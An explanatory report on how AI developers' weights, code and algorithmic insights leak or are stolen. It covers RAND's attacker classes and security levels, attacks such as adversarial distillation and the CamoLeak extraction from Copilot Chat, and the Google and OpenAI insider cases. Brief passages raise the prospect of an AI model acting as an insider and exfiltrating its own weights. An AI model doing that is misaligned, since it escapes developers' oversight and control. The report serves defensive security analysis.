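# Leaks and unauthorised access in AI development, and how companies and governments work together against them

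## What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that build general-purpose AI models, the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. Building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science. The result is a set of files that anyone with access can copy, and know-how that employees can pass on. Rivals, criminals and foreign governments have reason to want both.

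Security engineers use "exfiltration" to mean moving data out of an organisation's systems without permission. "Leak" is a broader term that also covers cases where no data leaves a system, such as a researcher describing a secret technique at a party.

### What exists at each stage of building a model

Developers begin work on a model by collecting enormous numbers of examples from across the internet, removing duplicates, and filtering out harmful material. The raw collection is less valuable to a thief than the developer's selection from it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that training data often come from public sources or commercial aggregators, so the developer has little exclusive control over them. The selection is worth more because a rival can learn from it which sources and filters work. Data theft may also harm people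 whose information is in the records, even if they have never heard of the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fewer privacy violations among the benefits of careful curation, which implies that uncurated collections contain personal information. Developers also gather feedback from users after release.

The next step is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the data through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. When the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts those strengths. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting strengths are the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

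Long before the weights are final, a team building an AI model produces development artefacts, which include everything other than the weights, such as code, logs, internal documents, test results and access keys. Stolen code gives a thief a working implementation, not just the idea, and experiment results save the thief from repeating the failures. Spending by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gives some sense of what this material is worth. The company reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of one model, excluding earlier research and trial runs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion study to the one on weights, cites analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware serves many projects, so the gap between the two figures is not the price of the experiments,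 but it does show how little of a developer's spending the final run may represent.

Some of what the team learns is algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. It may concern how to design the network, prepare data, refine a trained model, or run the finished model more cheaply. An insight can take anywhere from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code to set out. The transformer, the network design that most leading models now use, can be described briefly, and experts at RAND's workshop thought that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call.

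A stolen insight can help a thief build better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed halves three times in two years, so someone who knew every technique discovered in that time could match a two-year-old result with an eighth of the original computing. Theft alone would save less than that, because researchers published many of those techniques, including the transformer. A thief who has no chips, data or engineers can't use a training recipe, but could sell it.

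Pre-training produces a base model, which is knowledgeable but hard to use. In post-training, the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, alternating this with tests until the model meets its specification. Much of the training to refuse dangerous requests happens at this stage. The test results are sensitive because they record where the model still fails. Post-training also produces the final weights, which a thief could use with less further work than any other asset.

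RAND lists only two things a thief needs in order to use stolen weights: the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. In 2024, RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, a thousand dollars would buy at least 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words, from a model that had cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The largest models still require serious hardware and skilled staff, so a well-equipped thief is more likely than a hobbyist to be able to use them at once. Weights also reveal some of the insights that went into them.

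In a letter to nine AI companies, US senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley compared the theft of weights to stealing a finished product rather than a blueprint (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The comparison holds at first, but over time the blueprint may be worth more, because a good training method improves every later model while a stolen model becomes outdated. RAND's researchers make this argument for certain insights, and it explains why a developer has to protect its training methods as well as its weights.

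Weights are also easier to guard than insights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a security team may notice an unusual transfer of that size, and few employees need to read the whole file. Insights sit in code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and many people need them to do their jobs. However, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group working on the strongest grade of protection, said in the talk *Security* that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops as well as in data centres.

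At release, engineers connect the model to other software, such as a chat interface and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Customers usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the model and receive its answers while the weights stay with the developer. Access keys, the passwords and digital credentials that people and programs use to identify themselves, matter at every stage. A thief with a customer's key may only get free use of the model. An engineer's key may give access to the code or the weights, and a thief using it can look like an employee doing their job.

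### Four ways out

The same file can leave by different routes, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access given for work. In the best-known case, prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to personal accounts over about a year. He copied material into a notes application and converted it to PDF files. Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets* reports that, according to prosecutors, this helped him evade Google's system for detecting data loss. A jury convicted him in 2026.

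An outsider first has to gain access, for example by exploiting a flaw in software that nobody has updated, tricking an employee into giving up a password, or compromising a supplier. Once inside, the intruder often uses an employee's credentials, so the break-in can look like an insider's theft until someone checks who was using them.

Accidental exposure begins without a thief. Someone sets the permissions on a storage system wrongly, leaves a key where strangers can find it, or keeps a second copy of a sensitive file in a less secure place. People also expose insights through conference talks and casual conversation. The 20 experts whom RAND consulted in 2025 rated weaknesses in personnel and processes as highly feasible openings for every class of attacker. Their rating is a judgment, not a count of incidents, but it fits the nature of insights, which people can reveal in conversations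 that network monitors don't detect.

The remaining route runs through the product itself. Anyone who can question a model can study its answers, and some facts about its design show from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that outsiders can partly infer a new model's architecture from its outputs, its response times and its published test scores, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. A competitor can also use the answers as teaching material. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is an ordinary technique, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. It becomes adversarial distillation when someone does it without the owner's permission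 in order to copy the model's abilities. The copyist never touches the weights, and ends up with a different model that imitates some of what the original can do. (The same American developers face accusations that they trained their models on other people's data without permission, which complicates their complaint.)

### Who wants it, and what harm follows

Rivals want to catch up without paying for the research. Criminals want something to sell or use in further crimes. States may want military or economic advantage, and they can use their intelligence services to get it. RAND sorts these threats into five classes of operational capacity, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and matches each class with a security level.

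In practice, these categories overlap. Prosecutors said that Ding was secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded, which would make him both an insider and an emerging rival. In their letter, the senators add that, according to the Justice Department, Chinese national policies encouraging an AI industry had motivated him, but they do not claim that he acted on the government's orders.

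The model itself is a less familiar potential threat. Thiergart argues that developers should treat capable AI systems inside a data centre as a new type of insider threat, and the senators asked companies what they would do if one of their own models or agents tried to exfiltrate weights.

Commercial loss is the simpler of the two harms. A developer can spend years and large sums building a lead that a competitor then obtains for the much smaller cost of a bribe or a few thousand accounts. The owner bears most of the harm, and outsiders may even gain from cheaper products.

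If a model's weights are stolen, its dangerous abilities can spread without safeguards, which puts everyone outside the company at risk. Post-training builds some safeguards into the weights, but anyone who has the file can remove them with further training. Other safeguards are filters in the surrounding software, which a thief has no reason to copy. The developer can no longer see what people do with the stolen model or close an abuser's account, and nobody can recall the copies.

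How serious this second harm is depends on what has leaked and what anyone can already get for free. A technique that lowers the barrier to building weapons is a greater concern than one that improves medical reasoning, though RAND's researchers call the wider effect of spreading general improvements "a complex and highly contested question". Freely downloadable models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If that holds, a stolen model gives a malicious user a head start of only months. That could still matter if the model has an ability that defenders have had no time to prepare for.

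### Why a published model is not a leak

Those downloadable models are called open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Most such releases leave out the datasets and the training pipeline, so the popular name "open source" overstates how much is released.

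A deliberate release is not a leak, because the owner has chosen to give the file away. RAND excludes such models from its study, reasoning that securing particular copies of a public file has no value. Developers release models this way so that outside researchers can inspect them, hospitals or firms with sensitive data can run them on their own premises, and smaller companies can build on them. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote the framework with the research group Concordia AI, publishes such models itself and so has an interest in defending them, though the framework describes the dangers openly.

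Publishing a model's weights creates dangers similar to those of a theft, because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer can neither monitor what they do nor reverse the release. Unlike a theft, a planned release gives the developer time to remove dangerous material from the training data, test how the model behaves after hostile retraining, and hold it back if the results are bad. Open-weight developers still have to protect their unreleased models, data, methods and keys from leaks.

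### Why defence involves both companies and governments

Companies run the systems and are usually the first to see that something is wrong, but they cannot search a suspect's home or arrest anyone. In December 2023 Google learned that Ding had been uploading files, and an internal investigator confronted him. The FBI then obtained warrants for his house and cloud account, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. In October 2026 OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room, and federal authorities arrested an engineer at the company, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The engineer has been charged but not yet tried. Governments can also pool what they know about attackers who go from one company to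 the next. In September 2026 three US agencies (CISA, which handles civilian cybersecurity, the NSA and the FBI) named six Chinese companies that they accuse of adversarial distillation and told developers which patterns of use to look for, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Thiergart argues that no company can defend itself sufficiently against the most capable states without government help. Governments depend on companies to tell them what has happened, and in April 2026 the two senators were still asking nine of the largest developers whether they had a policy for doing so.

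## How attackers could get in, according to expert threat models

National security experts told RAND, for its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the vast majority of well-funded state operations they knew about never became public. A list of known break-ins therefore misses many attacks, so RAND asked specialists which attacks would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did the same for algorithmic insights in the companion study, which RAND published in July 2026.

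The security levels in each study are based on a list of attack vectors. An attack vector is a single technique that brings a thief closer to the material, such as guessing a password or bribing an engineer. Real attacks usually chain several together.

### How RAND collected the judgements

The researchers interviewed 32 people for the study of weights. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* mentions that Dan Lahav, one of the study's co-authors, is chief executive of a security firm. He therefore has a commercial interest in how seriously developers take these threats.

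RAND listed a technique if its researchers found evidence of its use in a real attack. They also included techniques that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts said states had used without leaving a public record. The final list had 38 techniques. The experts then scored how feasible each one was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

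A score is the rough likelihood that a single operation using that technique would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other techniques to reach them. Repeated attempts raise the odds. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, so a technique with a low score can still be a serious risk if that class has many attackers.

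The scores represent what the researchers call a "conceptual 'center of mass'" of expert opinion, not strict averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The researchers overruled any expert who called an attack infeasible when documented cases existed.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop for their study in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more contributed remotely. They included four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence (recruiting, deceiving or pressuring people), three in hardware security and two managers of security products. There was also one specialist each in supply chains, radio attacks, AI research and AI safety. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. With only one AI researcher listed, the panel was better placed to judge attacks than how much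 the defences would slow research.

These experts answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible and whether a defence could reduce it, and the team converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that most of the panel thought an attack was possible, not that they thought it would usually succeed. The team then compared the perceived strength of attackers and defences at each level, and adjusted levels that looked too weak or too strong. Because both figures came from the same panel, the comparison would not expose a mistake that its members shared. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers another subject, and the published ratings are given in words rather than numbers.

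Judgements like these can show that a route exists and is easier for one attacker than for another, but not how often anyone attacks an AI developer. They are most convincing where documented attacks support them.

RAND gives several reasons to suspect that its scores are too low. Capable states probably have techniques that the experts don't know about. Security specialists also often judge an attack's difficulty by what it would cost to develop, but a state that already has the tools can reuse them for much less.

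### Five classes of attacker

Both studies use the same classes of operational capacity. The classes apply to operations rather than organisations, so a skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks at random and as OC3 when it puts months of work into one target.

| Class | Roughly equivalent to | Time and budget for one operation | Typical examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise and no existing tools or access | Several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
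| OC2 | One broadly capable person with their own attack infrastructure | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months, up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with the legal cover and communications access of a state | A year, up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
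| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and access built up over decades | Years, up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

For about $180, an OC1 attacker can buy a USB cable with a hidden chip that lets them control a computer remotely. A zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's whole budget, and an OC3 group could not afford the most expensive.

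RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because it judged that defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ. A senior researcher acting alone already has the access that a hacking team would spend months trying to get.

RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. That is plausible given that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a 2013 *Washington Post* report that RAND cites. However, the total doesn't show how many were as demanding as an OC4 operation, or whether any had a target like an AI company.

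### Three routes compared

The 44 vectors in the study of insights fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, attacks through people, surveillance and network interception, physical intrusion, and attacks through suppliers. The vectors even include military takeover, which is plausible because soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup.

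Six of the vectors are new and exist because people can see or hear an insight, remember it, or coax it out of someone or something. They include reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing out a researcher in friendly conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the other 38 as inherited from the earlier study of weights, but only 30 of that study's entries reappear under the same or similar names. The entries that disappeared include password-guessing and distillation, and their replacements include seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants.

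The experts thought that every class of attacker, including amateurs, could use login credentials that someone has left exposed. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes that programmers upload to GitHub, a popular site for storing code, contain unprotected secrets. A second login step helps, but slightly more advanced trickery can defeat its most common forms. More capable attackers differ mainly in what they do next, such as using one employee's account to obtain an administrator's.

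The experts' feasibility rating for an attack through a compromised supplier depends on whether the supplier provides software or hardware. They rated attacks through software suppliers as highly feasible for every class of attacker. AI developers build on large amounts of free, publicly available code, so an attacker who adds malicious code to one package can reach every firm that installs it. In December 2022, attackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, and extracted data from the infected machines.

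They thought that tampering with hardware was much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the access to factories and shipments that states have. According to press reports from 2015, the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to Syria, implanted malicious software in it and sent it on.

The workshop participants worried most about human intelligence, which includes recruiting employees. It has a high rating for every class of attacker, but the category covers both very cheap and very expensive methods. An amateur with $1,000 (OC1) is unlikely to bribe a well-paid researcher, so the high rating for that class probably reflects casual conversation and talkative former employees more than recruitment.

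Attackers with larger budgets can realistically bribe employees, and states can also threaten an employee's family or plant a job candidate. Intelligence services may train these candidates long before choosing which company they will apply to. RAND calls this method costly but highly effective.

Few techniques on the list are limited to states. In the study of weights, only eight of the 38 vectors received the lowest score for OC1 to OC3 and a higher one for OC4 or OC5. States have more money and patience and are better able to combine techniques, but criminals can use many of the same openings if a developer neglects ordinary security.

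### Why limits on outgoing data protect weights but not insights

The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the connection speed. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills 1 terabyte, or one million megabytes. Copying it takes about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second, or about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second.

A developer can therefore slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If the limit is 1 megabyte a second and the security team notices the transfer after a day, the thief has 86.4 gigabytes, which is less than 9 per cent of the file and not enough for a working model. The limit need not stop people from using the model, because questions and answers are far smaller than the weights.

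Limiting network traffic does not fully protect a model's weights. A thief can halve the copying time by storing each weight in half a byte, at some loss of quality, and can use several routes out of the network at once if they find them. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive. Even so, it slows copying over the network, which gives the defender a chance to intervene.

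Upload limits that slow the theft of model weights would barely slow the theft of insights. One suggestion in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues was that an insight might be conveyed in a 30-minute call. At 150 words a minute, that is 4,500 words, or roughly 27 kilobytes of text. The 1-megabyte-per-second limit that delays the weights for 11.6 days would delay this text for about three-hundredths of a second. A limit low enough to cause a meaningful delay would also block ordinary email.

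Some techniques that would be useless for copying weights therefore seriously threaten insights. In a 2016 experiment that the researchers cite, friendly hackers tried to read sensitive information from screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, including a bag of crisps, vibrating from the sound. The recorder from OpenAI's conference room would also belong in this category.

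### Compartmentalisation

If a company can't reliably stop a short message from leaving, it can limit what any one person or machine could put in it. Compartmentalisation does this by giving each person and system only the information they need. A developer might separate its network designs from its methods for preparing data, or its existing models from its plans for the next ones. A single theft then exposes only part of the information, and fewer people know enough to reproduce the whole.

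Suppose a recipe is divided among four compartments and a spy has a one-in-five chance of recruiting someone in each. If the four attempts are independent, the spy has a one-in-625 chance of obtaining the whole recipe. In practice they may not be independent, because a shared administrator, database or supplier can give access to several compartments at once. Much of the expense at the higher levels goes towards removing those links.

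AI tools can create new routes to unauthorised access. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Attackers can also exploit these assistants. In 2025, researchers showed that a flaw called CamoLeak in GitHub's Copilot Chat let outsiders extract access keys and source code from private projects.

Compartmentalisation also hinders research, particularly in AI, where people often need to combine ideas from different areas. A researcher who can't see a colleague's results may repeat failed experiments or miss a useful connection.

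### What each level adds and what it costs

RAND defines five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define matching levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5. The levels are cumulative, and each ISL starts from the protections in the corresponding SL. A company may still choose different targets for the two, for example SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights.

The researchers show how daily work changes by following a request at an invented company. One team has developed a training recipe that saves a large amount of computing. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. Without controls, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

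**Level 1** should stop most amateurs. The company requires a second login step, encrypts its devices and network traffic, and controls access to its systems. To protect insights, it also keeps experimental models off the public internet, disables macros (small programs embedded in office documents), and installs software that watches for intruders. Employees hardly notice these measures. Dr Chen can still open the full recipe, and so can anyone who steals any employee's password and gets past the second login step.

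**Level 2** is meant to protect against professional hackers who look for easy targets. One of its rules is that weights stay on servers and never on laptops. The developers that Thiergart described as keeping weights on researchers' laptops would not meet this requirement. It is harder to keep insights off researchers' own machines, so ISL2 relies on encryption, remote wiping of lost devices, and prompt removal of access when someone leaves.

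It also introduces informal compartments. Dr Chen asks her manager for the other team's recipe, the manager speaks to that team's leader, and Dr Chen receives a summary instead. This costs little money, but employees used to open discussion have to accept that they can't see some of their colleagues' work.

At level 3, where the threats are criminal syndicates and insiders, the company no longer relies on managers' discretion. Each compartment gets a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and software enforces the boundaries. Dr Chen receives a summary that omits the techniques, and the system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged material.

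Staff can't use personal devices for research or plug in USB drives. The company restricts copying and screenshots, checks desks, screens new employees and monitors accounts for unusual behaviour. Engineers must have outside code reviewed before using it. These rules slow people down, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare them with what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

**Level 4** is a much larger step because the company must resist standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. Systems running the most sensitive work are not connected to the internet, and each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls one compartment learns nothing about the others. Two people must approve Dr Chen's request. Her copy of the summary carries a unique marker that would identify it if it leaked, and the software restricts any document she bases on it.

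An employee leaves her phone outside secure areas, which have no Wi-Fi, and guards may search her bag when she leaves. She needs approval for foreign travel, and staff with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company makes people in powerful roles take holidays so that a substitute might notice something wrong. It also bans coding assistants that send material to outside vendors. Its buildings may need soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals.

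**Level 5** is meant to protect against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Dr Chen no longer knows who works on the recipe. An administrative office passes on her request, two researchers prepare the summary in a secure facility, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then transfer it on a storage device at an agreed handover point.

Employees can no longer work on insights remotely. Those in the most sensitive compartments can belong to only one compartment, and some might have to live on site. Different compartments use different suppliers, so that one tampered product doesn't expose them all. The company doesn't make exceptions even when critical systems fail.

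RAND describes a system at each of its first four security levels as one that "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, but for SL5, the highest level, it writes only that someone "could plausibly" claim this. The caution is reasonable, because US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Neither study tested its benchmarks by having a team attack an organisation that met them. The levels are informed estimates of what a defence would need, and the researchers warn against treating them as a compliance checklist.

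### Why the top levels may need a government

Some measures at ISL4 and ISL5 depend on powers or knowledge that companies lack. A company can commission an ordinary background check, but ISL5 calls for people with a national security clearance or equivalent verification. Access would stay within one country's clearance system and would not routinely be shared with foreign-national staff. At a company that recruits internationally, this could exclude some of the people who developed the insights.

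The most sensitive facilities would have to meet the standard that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most closely guarded information. Construction and accreditation can take years and may require coordination with the government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some measures "might require government support", but they don't specify which agency would provide it or on what terms. They advise companies that may need these levels of security to start planning early, because secure buildings and cleared staff can't be arranged at short notice.

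In some countries, government involvement is itself a risk. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. The weights would be much harder to protect if the company's own government had a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home.

### Where the experts disagreed

In the study of weights, the experts' opinions varied little on ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They differed much more over OC4 and OC5, and over physical intrusion, suppliers and human intelligence. They were especially divided on side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's radio emissions or sounds, and on whether attackers have access to many zero-days. Most agreed that nobody could yet say how feasible AI-specific attacks were. These divisions matter because the least certain ratings are for the attackers that justify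 the most expensive defences.

The later panel agreed that insights need compartmentalisation, that people are a primary risk, and that the measures at ISL1 and ISL2 are sensible, but it disagreed about physical security. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded facilities were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. Each group may have been generalising from the attacks it knew, since people who defend corporate networks rarely encounter hidden microphones, while former intelligence officers may have seen them work.

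Measures that would damage a company's productivity or culture were even more controversial. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that advocates of strict security and those who emphasised the disruption it would cause generally agreed that security was needed and that strict measures would be highly disruptive. They disagreed about whether a given company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

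## Theft by employees in the court record

RAND's experts judged how easily an insider could take material from an AI developer. Criminal cases add evidence about particular people, which defence lawyers can challenge and a judge or jury can reject. In the Google case, Linwei Ding has been tried and sentenced. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer arrested over the hidden recorder at OpenAI, had not stood trial by early December 2026, so the accusations against him remain unproven.

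### What the law protects

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. This can include a chip design, a training recipe or a record of failed experiments, but not a technique the company has published.

The requirement that companies take reasonable measures to protect their secrets stops them from claiming as secret what they let anyone read, and it gives employees fair warning of what they may not take. The measures needn't be perfect, since otherwise every successful theft would prove that the information was never secret. Courts consider steps such as restricted access, confidentiality agreements and monitoring. Staff warnings about wide internal access at OpenAI therefore also matter legally, because a company that lets most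 employees open a document may struggle to show later that it protected it.

To prove theft of a trade secret, prosecutors must show that someone knowingly took it without permission, intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. To prove economic espionage, which is a separate offence, they must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one, and not just an ordinary foreign company. The maximum sentence for economic espionage is 15 years per count, compared with 10 for theft of a trade secret.

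An employee can commit espionage without a foreign government taking part in the theft. Ding argued before his trial that he couldn't have committed espionage because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this, according to Courthouse News, because the text of the law has no such requirement, despite the word "espionage" in its title.

### The Google case

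Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its AI data centres. According to the indictment, as described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors have put the number of files at more than 500 and, in a 2025 indictment, at more than 1,000. At trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

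The files described how Google builds computers large enough to train leading models, and prosecutors divided them into seven categories of trade secret. The Justice Department's announcement, reprinted in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*, lists Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that lets chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a specialised network card. None of these items included model weights. A rival would still have had to build the machines and train a model, but could have skipped some of the trial and error.

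Around June 2022, a few weeks after the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either. They also alleged that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google identity card to make it seem that he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

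Google missed the uploads for about eighteen months. According to the original indictment of March 2024, the company first noticed a problem in early December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material in his possession. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, and only after that searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads.

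Google cut off Ding's access, found the badge trick on camera footage and collected his laptop. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, and later searched the cloud account. Google said at the time of his arrest that it had quickly referred the case to law enforcement. That is fair if measured from when it discovered the full theft, but the search of his home came five weeks after the first alert. Ding had used part of that time to download stolen files to his own computer.

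A grand jury first charged a former Google employee with four counts of trade-secret theft, then replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, jurors deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports.

In August, Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions and left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He wrote that the evidence couldn't show beyond a reasonable doubt that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

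The dates help to explain the ruling, because some of the clearest evidence that Ding appealed to the Chinese state came after the uploads. In November 2023 he circulated a Zhisuan document proposing to replicate Google's computing platform and adapt it to China's conditions, and late that year he applied to a government-backed programme to attract technical talent. A person can steal something for his own business and only later think of offering it to a government. Prosecutors can appeal against an acquittal of this kind, because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

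On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000. Reports differ on the size of the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives $25,000.

The sentence was far below the ten-year maximum for a single theft count but above the standard range of zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for what Ding had done. Federal guidelines tie theft sentences largely to financial loss, an awkward measure for stolen know-how because the owner still has its files and the thief may not have built anything with them yet.

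In the August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though a theft can be persistent and still badly organised. If the first is right, it is worrying for Google that a disorganised thief copied its files for almost a year without anyone noticing.

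### The OpenAI case

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he used one of the company's AI tools to plan his recordings. According to *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an article on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, between 17 August and 16 September 2026 he asked where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings were scheduled in a particular room that day.

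Other alleged queries concerned OpenAI's dealings with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the *Financial Times* in *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, identifies the tool as Codex, an OpenAI product, and reports that Alfozan looked for details of a visit by ministry officials on 9 September, including internal messages about it. If the allegation is true, it illustrates the danger that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw in assistants with broad access. A colleague asked for the same details might have wondered why an engineer wanted them.

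Prosecutors say that he also used a chatbot account belonging to his wife to ask how to build a recorder and reach it remotely.

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder during what Antena 3 describes as a routine check. It was behind the television in a conference room that executives used, hidden in toilet paper and connected to one of the set's USB sockets. Its contents were encrypted. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. According to the US Department of Justice, executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments in that room, and Alfozan had no authority to join those meetings.

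After the discovery, a camera in the room filmed Alfozan on 5 October as he entered and appeared to check behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag left in another room and found a similar recorder, along with his wallet and identity card. OpenAI passed the matter to the FBI, whose agents arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI fired him that day.

On 23 November, prosecutors told the court that FBI searches had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. Some had AI-generated transcripts, and he appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox, a file-sharing service (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). If the dates are right, he had been recording for weeks before anyone installed the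 device that OpenAI found.

After the arrest, OpenAI said it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). This is reassuring about files, but it doesn't rule out the loss of algorithmic insights, which people might well discuss in a meeting about unpublished research.

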